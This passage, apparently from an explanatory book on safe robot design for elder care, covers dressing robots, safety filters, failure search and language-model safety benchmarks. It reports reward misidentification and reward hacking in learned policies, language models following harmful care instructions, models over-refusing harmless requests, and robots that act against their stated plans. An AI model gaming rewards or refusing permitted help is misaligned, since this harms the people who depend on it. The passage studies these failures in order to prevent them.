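where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the designer picks. If the planner asks for the movement u*, the filter chooses the *u* that makes (u − u*)² as small as possible while meeting the condition. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. At the limit, *h* is zero and may not fall at all. So if the robot starts with some margin and the condition always holds, it never crosses the limit.

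Suppose the gripper should come no closer than 5 cm to her forearm, which is still. If *d* is the distance in metres, then h = d − 0.05. Moving towards her at speed *u* reduces *h* at the rate *u*, so the condition becomes u ≤ α × h. With α = 2 per second and a planner that asks for 0.25 m/s:

| Distance | h | Fastest allowed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.25 | 0.50 m/s | 0.25 m/s, as planned |
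| 15 cm | 0.10 | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 7 cm | 0.02 | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 | Stops |

If her arm moves towards the gripper at speed *w*, the condition becomes u ≤ α × h − w. At 15 cm and 0.3 m/s, the limit on *u* is −0.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If her arm moves at 1.6 m/s from the same distance, the robot has to retreat at 1.4 m/s. If it can't move that fast, no movement satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. The designer has to choose *h* so that a permitted movement always exists, for example by measuring the margin from the separation distance instead of from a fixed 5 cm.

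For the sleeve, *h* can be the remaining force, 15 N minus the pull on the gripper. With the same cloth as before, the pull of a caught cuff rises by 1,000 N per second for each metre per second of speed. With α = 10 per second, the robot may move at up to 0.1 m/s when the pull is 5 N and up to 0.02 m/s when it is 13 N. If she then draws her arm back at 0.05 m/s, the limit becomes 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 m/s, so the gripper has to follow her.

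A nurse would want this behaviour, but it depends on an up-to-date force reading. If the reading is 0.1 seconds old and the gripper has been moving at 0.1 m/s, the cloth has stretched another centimetre and the pull is already 15 N while the filter is still using 5 N. A cuff that is stiffer than the designer assumed causes a similar error. A smaller α leaves more room for both errors but slows the sleeve.

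Designers can write other limits in the same form. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, cites work on control barrier functions and on controllers that limit a robot's energy. *ContactRL* (2025) tested a learned policy, with a barrier-function filter on top, on a small industrial arm that took objects from people's hands. In 360 handovers by 12 participants, the force stayed below 7 N in 95 per cent of trials. The researchers regard this as comfortable, and for most people it probably is. For a designer planning for the worst credible case, the other 18 or so handovers matter more. Some participants consistently allowed higher forces than others, so an average over all 12 would be a poor guide to one cautious woman.

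### When the sleeve hides the arm

All these methods depend on knowing where her arm is. Bansal and colleagues assume that the robot can always sense the person's position accurately. But a sleeve covers the arm as it goes on, so a dressing robot loses sight of the arm when it most needs to see it. If the camera last saw her hand half a second ago, the hand could now be 0.8 m from where it was. Pulling up the sleeve takes several seconds, and long before it is done the reachable set includes everywhere she can reach.

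The force reading does not fully make up for this. Zhu, Gienger and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Need a Hand?*, explain that soft cloth does not pass force on directly, so it is hard to tell what the person feels. A snagged thumb and ordinary friction along the forearm can both show up as 10 N at the gripper.

Zhu and colleagues copied the two-handed technique care professionals use to dress people. One robot arm pulls the sleeve while a second holds the person's hand and gently straightens the elbow so that the cloth doesn't get stuck there. The software locates the person's hand from the second robot arm's joint sensors, without a camera. It assumes the shoulder is fixed and calculates the posture of the person's arm from the positions of the hand and shoulder.

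The calculation is sensitive to that last assumption. Suppose her forearm is 25 cm long, her upper arm 30 cm, and her hand 50 cm from her shoulder. These lengths form a triangle with an angle of about 131 degrees at the elbow. If she leans forward so that her shoulder moves 5 cm closer to her hand, the true angle is about 109 degrees, and the software's estimate is off by more than 20 degrees. Having her sit back in a chair would make this less likely, and a sensor on the backrest could warn the robot when she leans forward.

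Holding her hand also takes away her simplest way of refusing, which is to pull her arm out. A robot that holds her hand should let go when she pulls and treat the pull as a refusal. The woman's robot has only one arm, so it can't hold her hand while it uses the cloth. The magnetic joint in its gripper is the better protection under the cloth because it needs no sensor, although it won't soften a knock from the gripper itself.

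### Trials with people who move

*Dressing in Motion* (2026) notes that earlier dressing systems commonly assumed the person's arm would stay still, and that real-time adaptation to a moving arm remains limited. Its method learns from demonstrations on still arms but tracks the arm's movement while the robot works.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, tested a learned policy that combines camera images with force readings and is designed for moving arms that the camera sees only in part. Twelve participants completed 264 dressing trials, which is much better evidence than a test on a single subject in a sleeveless jacket. But 22 trials per person is less than two weeks of dressing twice a day, so a reaction that a person has once a month would probably not appear.

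The choice of participants and instructions can also hide the problem. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot wiped the arms and legs of eight people in a simulated bed bath, adapting to the contact each found uncomfortable. Seven preferred it to the alternative. None of the eight had a visible mobility limitation, and the researchers repeatedly reminded them to stay still. The results can help decide how hard to press on a shin, but they don't show what happens when someone pulls her leg away. A team that tests the cardigan robot should ask healthy volunteers to pull back, turn round and reach for the phone, without telling the robot's operators when.

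A learned policy does not by itself come with a proof of safe contact. The designer can put a filter under it, but the filter enforces only the limits written as an *h*. A limit on force is easy to write, but a limit on a sleeve rubbing her forearm is much harder, because the pull at the gripper may hardly change when the rubbing starts.

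## Training a robot to help and searching for its failures

A safety filter can stop a robot from pulling too hard, but it can't teach the robot to draw a sleeve over a bent elbow. Robots often learn such movements by *reinforcement learning*, in which the software tries actions, gets a reward for each one, and gradually favours those that earned more. The early attempts are bad, so researchers have the robot practise on a simulated person first.

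### Practising on a simulated person

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) describes free software in which simulated robots practise six kinds of care: scratching an itch, washing an arm, giving a drink, feeding, dressing, and lifting an arm back on to a bed. The simulated person has 40 movable joints and an average adult body. At the start of each attempt, the software picks an impairment at random, which may be a tremor, weak muscles or a reduced range of movement. These impairments include the stiff shoulder of the woman with the cardigan, but not her fragile skin or her confusion.

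Training a dressing policy repeats the same loop:

1. The robot starts with the sleeve of a hospital gown in its gripper.
2. Ten times a second, the policy receives the position of the gripper, the angles of the robot's joints, the force at the gripper, and the positions of some of the person's joints, such as the elbow.
3. The policy turns these readings into a small change in each joint of the robot's arm.
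4. The simulator calculates how the robot, the cloth and the person move, and issues a reward for that step.
5. The attempt ends after 20 seconds. After every 36 attempts, the training program adjusts the policy so that actions which earned more than expected become more likely.

Each policy went through 50,000 attempts, which took the computer about six days. A woman who gets dressed twice a day would need 68 years to provide that many.

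The reward for dressing has two parts. The first gives the robot points for bringing the sleeve's opening towards the person's hand, getting the sleeve on to the arm, and pulling it along the arm towards the shoulder. The second subtracts a weighted penalty for each thing that people are likely to mind. The weights are 0.25 for a fast-moving gripper, 0.01 for cloth pressing on the body and 1 for spilt food. Designers switch these penalties on or off for each task. The researchers set the same weights for all six tasks, so these weights are a reasonable default but do not describe any particular person's wishes.

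When the simulated person tried to hold still, the best of four robots succeeded in 88 of 100 feeding attempts but only 26 of 100 dressing attempts. Erickson and colleagues then trained the simulated person as well, giving person and robot the same reward. Success in dressing rose to 89 per cent, and the average gain over five tasks was 30.4 percentage points. But the simulated person had practised with the robot throughout training and had the same goal. The woman has had no such practice, and on an evening when she is confused she may not want to wear the cardigan.

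### Satisfying the reward in the wrong way

Suppose a designer writes a simpler reward (the figures here are invented). For each centimetre the gripper moves towards the shoulder, the robot earns 1 point and loses 0.01 points per newton of pull. It can also let go of the cloth, which scores 0. If the cuff catches on the woman's thumb, the next centimetre earns 1 − 0.01 × *F*, where *F* is the pull in newtons. This is more than 0 until the pull reaches 100 N, so the robot keeps pulling long after it should have stopped.

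The designer could raise the weight to 1/15, so that pulling stops being worthwhile at 15 N. But a robot that moves two centimetres per step would earn two points per step and keep pulling until the force reached 30 N. Because the force at which the robot stops pulling depends on its speed, a penalty is a poor substitute for a force limit. Rewarding centimetres of covered arm instead of gripper movement would help more, because a caught sleeve covers no more arm however hard the robot pulls.

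Published software also contains mistakes like this. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023), He, Erickson and colleagues used the itch-scratching task from Assistive Gym and found that its reward did not fully account for a robot swinging its arm and hitting the person. They added a penalty for touching anything other than the person's arms and raised the penalty for keeping the tool far away.

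Designers who can't write a good reward can have the software learn one from comparisons. Somebody watches two recordings, A and B, and picks the better. The software then looks for a reward *r* that makes these choices likely, usually by assuming that

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r(A) is the total reward for recording A. If the two totals are equal, the probability is one half, and if B's total is higher by 2, it is about 88 per cent.

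Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how well this works for feeding and itch scratching. They generated the comparisons from a known "true" reward instead of a real person's preferences, so they could check what the software had learned. They gave it 52,326 comparisons, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

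| | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons that the learned reward got right | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the robot trained on the true reward | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Success of the robot trained on the learned reward | 60.3% | 1.3% |

In feeding, the learned reward favoured a lower *signed* difference between the spoon and the mouth. The difference is +10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 when it is at the mouth, and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. Nearly all the recordings showed a spoon approaching from the front, where a lower number means a closer spoon. The robot learned to bring the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. The itch-scratching robot spun the last section of its arm in a circle.

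Testing the reward on fresh comparisons did not reveal the problem, because those comparisons came from the same kind of recording. Training a robot can reveal it, because training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that nobody recorded. The learned reward gave the bad feeding robot 277 points and the good one 124. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar mistake in a video game where the coin was always on the right. Software players could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

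Tien and colleagues also found that, in a simpler reaching task, the robot performed worse the more irrelevant measurements the software had. This seems to conflict with the advice from Milli and colleagues to include a feature when in doubt. But Milli and colleagues studied robots that inferred preferences from a person's orders and could fall back on obeying them. A robot training on a learned reward has no orders to fall back on, so every extra measurement is another chance for a coincidence in the recordings to become part of its goal.

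Tien and colleagues recommend collecting broader data and asking for more comparisons as training goes on. For the cardigan task, the team could train the robot in simulation, show the nurse the recordings that score highest, and add her verdicts to the data before training again. The software learns more from one picture of a spoon behind somebody's head than from another thousand pictures of ordinary meals. Inverse reward design would also help, because it makes a robot cautious in situations the designer never considered.

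### Dressing policies on real people

Simulators can show a robot what a sleeve looks like on an arm, but they are bad at calculating how hard the cloth presses. Real garments also stretch less and rub more than simulated ones. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a policy on simulated camera images and a separate model to predict force, using data from 264 dressings of 11 real people. At each step, the robot predicts the force that each of many small movements would cause. It discards any movement predicted to exceed 5.4 N and makes the remaining one that the camera policy rates highest. This works like a safety filter, except that it relies on a learned prediction.

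Ten other people, who kept their arms still, then tried the robot. It covered 81 per cent of the arm on average, compared with 71 per cent for two versions without the force prediction. The average force above the 5.4 N threshold was 0.089 N, compared with between 0.34 and 0.39 N for the other versions. Those versions often got the sleeve caught, which increased the force and left less of the arm covered.

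An average excess of 0.089 N could still include large peaks. A pull 8.9 N over the threshold in one step out of a hundred gives the same average, and would reach 14.3 N, just short of the 15 N at which the researchers stopped the trial. In about 4 per cent of steps, every movement the robot considered had a predicted force over the threshold, and it made the one with the lowest. Whether skin tears depends on the peak force, so a designer needs the highest force in each dressing as well as the average.

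Hao and colleagues trained a robot to dress people whose arms move. Their simulator could not reliably handle cloth on a moving arm, so they first trained the policy on still arms and then adjusted it with 192 dressings of eight people who moved. They learned the reward for these real dressings from 8,000 comparisons between pictures. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, made half of the comparisons. The other half followed the rule that the later of two pictures shows more progress. The researchers acknowledge that this rule is wrong when a sleeve has snagged. None of the people being dressed supplied any of the comparisons.

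They added a penalty for force, F, in newtons:

penalty = 0.1 × min(1, F/8)²

The penalty is 0.025 for a force of 4 N and 0.1 for 8 N. It stops growing at 8 N, so the robot is penalised no more for a force of 40 N than for one of 10 N. Only about 5 per cent of the recorded forces were above 8 N, so the cap may have made little difference in training. A separate rule protected against hard pulls by ending the trial at 18 N, which is more force than the woman's nurse ever uses.

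Of the 264 trials that followed, 168 used the new policy. In these, the sleeve covered 85 per cent of the whole arm and 74 per cent of the upper arm on average, and participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate. When they lowered their arms, coverage fell to 60 per cent of the whole arm and 40 per cent of the upper arm. The sleeve then hid most of the arm from the camera, and some participants pulled the cloth and the gripper down hard. A tired person with a stiff shoulder is quite likely to lower her arm. The robot also chose a new movement only about once a second, and an arm moving at 0.3 m/s travels 30 cm in that time.

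The policy in *Dressing in Motion*, from September 2026, can respond more than 50 times a second. It was trained by *imitation learning*, in which the software learns to copy recorded movements instead of maximising a reward. An operator steered the robot through 210 dressings of people who held still. While the robot works, the software measures how the patch of bare arm next to the sleeve has moved and shifts the planned movement to match.

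Nine participants made everyday movements such as waving or using a phone. The researchers report that the sleeve went on in 89 per cent of cases "over all 252 trials". But that total seems to include trials of the other policies tested, since each policy had only 36. If so, 89 per cent means 32 successes out of 36, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 74 and 97 per cent. The policy covered the whole arm when people waved, but only half of it when they reached to take an object.

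| | Sun and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | *Dressing in Motion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Arm | Still | Moving | Moving |
| Participants | 10, aged 19 to 36 | 12, aged 21 to 39 | 9 |
| Trials of the new policy | 80 | 168 | 36 |
| Average share of the arm covered | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| Force limit | 15 N | 18 N | 120 N |

The coverage figures are not directly comparable because the clothes and movements differed. The force limits are easier to compare, and they have become looser. The 2026 policy does not use force readings to choose its movements, and its 120 N limit is eight times what the nurse uses. Its participants judged the contact by comfort, which works for people who can feel it and say so. A designer who wants to use this policy for the woman should put a 15 N filter under it, measure coverage again, and expect a drop.

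### A simulated person who makes the robot fail

In all three studies, the researchers decided how people would move, or left it to the participants. This is a weak way to look for failures. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), people used a joystick to push a simulated four-legged robot with up to 100 N of force, trying to knock it over. Only three of them succeeded.

Software can search much harder, but if it may move the simulated person in any way, it will find failures that no real person would cause. RIGID, a method by He and colleagues, searches for failures that occur while the person still moves naturally. In their test case, a robot arm on a wheelchair scratches an itch on the person's arm, and only the person knows which of two places itches. The robot succeeds if it keeps proper contact with that place for 25 of the simulation's time steps.

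1. **Train a pair.** The researchers train a simulated person and a robot together, freeze the person's behaviour, and train a robot policy to help that person. The policy succeeds nearly every time.
2. **Record normal behaviour.** They save 40 recordings of the pair, ten minutes in all.
3. **Train a judge.** A program called a discriminator learns to tell these recordings from other movements. A movement counts as natural if the discriminator mistakes it for one of the originals.
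4. **Train an adversary.** A new simulated person learns to maximise −R − λD, where R is the robot's reward and D measures how far the person's movements are from the recordings. The number λ sets how much unnatural movement costs.
5. **Vary λ.** At λ = 0 the adversary does whatever hurts the robot's reward most. At a very high λ it behaves like the original person. The program tries many values, with more of them where naturalness changes suddenly.
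6. **Draw the curve.** Each adversary becomes a point on a graph, with naturalness along the bottom and the robot's failure up the side. RIGID joins the outermost points and measures the area under the curve. A smaller area means a more robust robot.

An invented example with three possible behaviours shows what λ does:

| The person's behaviour | R | D | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
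|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds still | 100 | 0 | −100 | **−100** | **−100** |
| Reaches for the phone | 30 | 10 | −30 | −40 | −130 |
| Flails | 0 | 60 | 0 | −60 | −600 |

The adversary picks the highest score in each column, so it flails at λ = 0, reaches for the phone at λ = 1 and holds still at λ = 10. Reaching for the phone is the useful discovery, because a designer can fix the robot's response to it and expect the fix to matter. RIGID looks for the worst credible case, to use the term applied to physical limits, and with the curve the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how unlikely a movement can be and still count as credible.

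Finding one curve took 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor time. The curve for robots with standard training showed many failures at moderate levels of naturalness, even though those robots almost never failed with the person they had trained with.

He and colleagues then compared the curve with the behaviour of real people in virtual reality. Eight novices let the robot scratch them, and one expert, a member of the research team, tried to make it fail. All their behaviour fell below the curve, so RIGID had found movements that were just as natural but worse for the robot. The expert found one of two robots easier to make fail, simply by extending an arm, and RIGID had given that robot the larger area. Fifteen other novices judged how closely RIGID's movements and the users' movements resembled the original recordings, and saw little difference between the two.

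These results support RIGID as a way of finding failures, but data from one expert and eight novices can't show that the curve contains every failure. The researchers' appendix suggests that it doesn't, because a search that measured naturalness by a different formula did worse in some respects but found failures that the first version had missed.

They also used the curve to compare four ways of training a robot:

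| Training | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 1.00 |
| With a population of three simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM, which learns to recognise different kinds of human behaviour | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Standard, then retrained on failures that RIGID found | 0.473 | 1.00 |

Judged by success rate alone, the standard robot and the retrained one perform equally well. He and colleagues write that the earlier methods improved on standard training, but PALM's larger area than the standard robot's contradicts this. The gap may mean little, because robots with the same standard training but different random starting points also produced different curves. Small differences between methods could therefore be due to chance.

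The retrained robot has the clearest lead, and its success rate with the ordinary simulated person did not fall. But RIGID was used both to find the failures it trained on and to test it afterward. A fairer test would use failures from another search, such as the one with the different formula for naturalness.

The greater difficulty for elder care is that the discriminator learned what counts as "natural" from a simulated person who cooperated with the robot. It would probably classify the woman snatching her arm away in fright as unnatural, even if she does this twice a week. The discriminator also assesses each moment separately. If the woman holds out her arm, withdraws it and holds it out again, each position looks normal, but the sequence could still confuse the robot. The first problem is fairly easy to fix. He and colleagues needed only ten minutes of recordings, and a designer could,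 with consent, record the nurse dressing the woman on good and bad mornings and train the discriminator on that.

### Newer simulated people

*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more lifelike simulated person for training a robot to help people stand up or lift them from a chair. A discriminator rewards the simulated person for moving like six real people recorded by motion capture. A second reward encourages variety in timing and posture, and the software also varies the person's size and strength. The researchers trained the robot on a scripted controller's successful attempts to assist the simulated person. The trained robot worked in simulation, and they report early success with standing up on a real robot after some training on real data.

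Their simulated person always cooperates and is not meant to recover from unfamiliar robot behaviour. The researchers filtered such cases out of the training data and counted them as failures in testing. That is fair scoring, but the tests don't show what happens when a resident lets go of the handle halfway up. Combining the two ideas looks promising. An adversary like RIGID's could search for failures while a discriminator trained on motion capture kept the adversary's movements human, which would remove RIGID's dependence on a simulated standard. The motion capture should then include people who need help to stand.

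*HARP-Bench* (2026) tests robots on 37 tabletop tasks with a simulated person who may give cues, join in, interrupt or just be nearby. Policies that succeeded more often were not consistently safer. Training with a person present helped in simulation, and also on a real robot in tasks where the person joined in, but handling interruptions remained unsolved. These are not care tasks, but interruptions are what the woman's robot will face most often. The researchers add that safety in simulation is not evidence of safe deployment.

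### How many trials a claim needs

A search like RIGID can show that a failure exists, but it doesn't measure how often the failure will happen. To estimate that rate, a team has to count failures in realistic trials. If a robot fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So a team that sees no failure in 300 trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 1 per cent. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

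A 1 per cent failure rate means three or four failures a year for someone who gets dressed once a day, and seven for the woman with the cardigan, who gets dressed twice a day.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures a year, dressed once a day | Failures a year, dressed twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8% | 29 | 58 |
| 168 | 1.8% | 6 | 13 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 to 4 | 7 |
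| 1,100 | 0.27% | 1 | 2 |
| 11,000 | 0.027% | 1 in ten years | 1 in five years |

The trial counts in the first two rows match those behind the 2026 and 2025 dressing policies. Even if nobody had been harmed in those trials, they could not rule out one harmful dressing a month. A single failure in 300 trials raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 1.6 per cent.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 300 trials come from 12 people with 25 dressings each, and that failure depends mostly on the person, such as the shape of an elbow. The team has then effectively tested only 12 cases. If the robot reliably failed with 22 per cent of people, about one in twenty groups of 12 would include none of them. And if none of the 12 has fragile skin, repeating the dressings will not show how the robot performs with people who do.

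Retraining also restarts the count of clean trials. A team that sees a failure in trial 250, adjusts the policy and gets through another 50 trials has 50 clean trials of the new policy, not 299. Teams will be reluctant to start again because trials with people are slow and tiring. Hao and colleagues kept to 22 dressings per person partly because most people's arms got tired in the earlier trials. It helps to settle the design in simulation first and save trials with people for a version the team does not expect to change.

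Recording the highest force in each trial also gives the team more information than recording only whether the trial succeeded. If the limit is 15 N and the force never exceeds 6 N in 300 dressings, the team has better grounds for confidence than if the force had reached 14 N in a dozen of them, even though all 300 would count as successes in both cases.

Parts that can be tested without a person can go through far more trials. A test rig could pull on the gripper's magnetic joint 11,000 times in a few days. If the joint parted at the right force every time, the highest plausible failure rate would be 0.027 per cent. Suppose the learned policy pulls too hard in at most 1 per cent of dressings. If the two failures are independent, they would happen together in fewer than three dressings in a million, or at most about once in 500 years for the woman. But they may not be independent, because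 a cuff twisted round her thumb could cause the policy to make an error and also pull on the joint from an angle that the rig never tried.

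## Choosing between rules and learning

Counting failures shows how well a learned policy works, but the team still has to decide which parts of the job to give it. Published tests offer little direct help with that decision. Sun and colleagues compared learned dressing policies with one another, and De Sanctis and colleagues checked written rules against the same rules. Neither team compared the mistakes of a rule-based robot and a learned one on the same care task, and neither did the 2025 and 2026 tests of robots run by language models. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review, calls the safety mechanisms in recent research "relatively modest" and finds that few studies systematically report how their robots fail. Any comparison therefore has to rest on how the two approaches work and on separate tests of each.

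### Five tasks compared

The table shows which approach is stronger for each task. These are judgements, not test results, and "neither" means that both approaches are weak.

| Task | Unforeseen cases | Proof | Fitting one person | Explaining an accident | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Learning, for understanding her words | Rules | Rules | Rules | Rules: a case falls between two clauses. Learning: the robot wears her down until she says yes. |
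| Sharing data | Neither | Rules | Rules | Rules | Rules: information leaves by a route nobody listed. Learning: privacy loses to safety. |
| Fetching | Learning | Rules, for what it may fetch | Both | Rules | Rules: the object is not on the list. Learning: the robot skilfully brings the wrong thing. |
| Dressing | Learning | Neither, without a filter | Learning | Neither | Rules: the sleeve sticks at a bent elbow. Learning: the robot pulls on after her arm drops. |
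| Lifting | Neither | Rules, if she cooperates | Rules | Rules | Rules: she lets go halfway up. Learning: an unfamiliar posture produces a bad movement. |

Rules suit reminders because the situations are few. A nurse can read the rule, a solver can search it for conflicts, and after a missed dose the log records which clause applied. Learning helps with the earlier step of working out what the woman meant. A keyword list would not connect "I had it with my soup" with a tablet. A language model could sort her answer into "already taken", "refuses" or "unclear" and leave the decision to the rule. *MEMOR-E* (2026) describes a robot for people with Alzheimer's disease that relies more heavily on a language model and reduces the danger by limiting what it can do. The robot helps only through a touchscreen, its actions are reversible, and it neither handles objects nor dispenses medicine.

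Sharing information is the clearest case for rules, because nobody can take back a message. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how ten vision-language models choose when values conflict. Each of its 8,707 scenes has a computer-generated picture of a home, a description of the robot's task, and several possible actions that favour different values. When not told which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. When told to put first a value they would have chosen anyway, they picked a suitable action in 65 to 80 per cent of cases. When told to put first a value they would not have chosen, they picked a suitable action in only 13 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for picking at random.

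The models failed partly because they misjudged which value an action served, but even when they got this right, they followed a conflicting instruction in only 16 to 29 per cent of cases. Training one of the smallest models on the scenes raised its score on conflicting instructions from 18 to 78 per cent, which still leaves more than one wrong choice in five. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may do better. Even so, a designer who wants to keep the woman's refusals from her daughter should block the message in software, not just instruct a model to respect her privacy. The designer should also check for other ways the daughter could find out, such as a weekly summary that gives the number of tablets left in the bottle.

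A robot that fetches things needs both rules and learning. It has to learn how to grip clothes, because nobody can write rules for every cardigan in every heap, but a nurse can list the bottles it may touch. After an accident, the records of a learned policy show what the camera recorded and how the arm moved, but not why. Some models also write out their reasoning, but the nurse should not accept this as the explanation. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) warns that a robot may produce a sensible plan and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

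The case for learning is strongest in dressing, where the variations are too many to list and mostly harmless. A policy could also adapt to the woman's stiff shoulder, but each retraining restarts the count of clean trials. Claims that a robot has got to know someone are also hard to check. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no benchmark that scores whether real robots do what real users intend over several sessions.

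Lifting a person involves the greatest forces, but engineers understand the mechanics well and can write a controller that includes an approved way of lowering the person. Learning might extend such a controller, like the one Ban and colleagues started from, to more bodies and postures, but it would not obviously help if the person let go halfway up.

### Hazards that do not show in geometry

Engineers usually define physical safety as staying out of a set of dangerous states, such as a pull above 15 N. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with *semantic safety*, which depends on what things mean. A robot cannot tell from positions and forces that it should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or leave a blanket on a heater.

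On most evenings, for example, the robot should not offer the woman with diabetes a glass of orange juice unprompted. When her blood sugar is too low, she may need one, although the physical task of handing it to her is the same.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that nobody can list all such constraints. A flat with 300 objects contains 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs, including the blanket and the heater. Whether that pair is dangerous depends on whether the heater is on, and other pairs depend on who is in the room. A general rule such as "do nothing harmful" is short, but something must still decide what counts as harm. Language models are an obvious candidate, because their training text mentions many hazards.

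Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading models of September 2025 using scenes based on American hospital records, including one of a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Given written descriptions, the three largest models picked the most likely of four injuries 92 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action would help, with a best score of 74 per cent. Two of the three did much worse with videos than with text.

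The researchers also gave models a plain limit, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The makers have since released newer models, and the researchers got better results than any of these by training a model to reason about its limits before answering. Still, a limit written into a model's instructions is much weaker than a constraint that other software enforces.

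Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested whether 72 language models would refuse harmful instructions while controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 such instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient the medicine labelled for another. The models' responses violated medical ethics 54.4 per cent of the time on average, from 6.3 per cent for the best model to 98.1 per cent for the worst. The median was 23.7 per cent for commercial models and 72.8 per cent for models that anyone can download. Extra medical training made no reliable difference.

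The test covered only plans, and another language model graded them. Real users will seldom give orders this harmful. But a tired daughter who picks up the wrong bottle gives the same order as a malicious one, so the robot needs to recognize that the order is harmful.

Nakao and Takemoto then added a written reminder to behave responsibly to the 17 worst models. This lowered their average violation rate from 90.1 to only 84.6 per cent. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3 per cent of harmless instructions, up from 7 per cent. Among the Claude models, which had the lowest violation rates, the stricter ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them. Such refusals can endanger people who depend on a robot, for example to bring them water.

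More specific written rules may work better. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that adding a list of safety rules at the start of a model's instructions raised its agreement with the desired answers from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of rules and learning, although it compares learning alone with learning plus rules. The models and questions differed from Nakao and Takemoto's, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the wording of the rules.

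*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The researchers built pairs of scenes that need almost the same movement but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They sorted the hazards into seven kinds, based partly on ISO 13482. In simulation, models trained only on safe examples got better at the dangerous tasks as they got better at the safe ones. The team then ran 100 trials of each instruction on a real arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby. The figures are the percentage of trials in which the arm completed the task.

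| Task | Safe version, ordinary training | Dangerous version, ordinary training | Safe version, with refusal examples | Dangerous version, with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting something into a socket | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
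| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

The refusal examples showed the arm starting towards the object and then turning back. Adding them to training cut dangerous completions to 2 in 500 trials, and the arm stayed about as good at the safe tasks. The result is impressive, but it covers only dangers that somebody had thought of. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that looked or sounded alike, and the woman's tablets may well come in the same kind of bottle as her neighbour's.

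Chen and colleagues also show why a low completion rate can mislead. In the simulated socket task, one model completed the dangerous act slightly less often than another (34 against 36 per cent) but came within a moment of completing it more often (62 against 46 per cent). Its lower completion rate reflected clumsiness rather than greater safety. A team testing a care robot should therefore record how far the arm got as well as whether it completed the act.

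### Putting the two in layers

Since rules and learning fail in different ways, designers can combine them. In a *layered design*, a learned policy proposes each action, and written rules can forbid it or replace it with another. A safety filter then limits the robot's movement, and the hardware limits what can happen if all the software is wrong. SLEEC@run.time applies written rules alongside a robot's own software in this way.

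Some teams add a second model to judge cases the rules do not cover. Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model check each simulated task and hold the arm still if the task looked dangerous. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, three quarters of the food hazards and none of the hazards to property. It also blocked a third of the safe scenes in the fire category. A robot with this check might reliably keep a blanket off the heater but still throw out the woman's wedding ring with the tissues on her bedside table.

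The companion robot in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) uses a separate model to detect falls. If the person the robot is following seems to have fallen, that model overrides the robot's current task and stops the robot. Stopping is sensible for a robot that follows someone, but it would be wrong for a robot that was physically supporting them. The team has not yet tested the robot in a care home.

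Here is the cardigan again, with invented figures:

1. **The policy proposes.** It looks at the camera image and the force reading, and suggests moving the gripper 3 cm towards her shoulder at 0.25 m/s.
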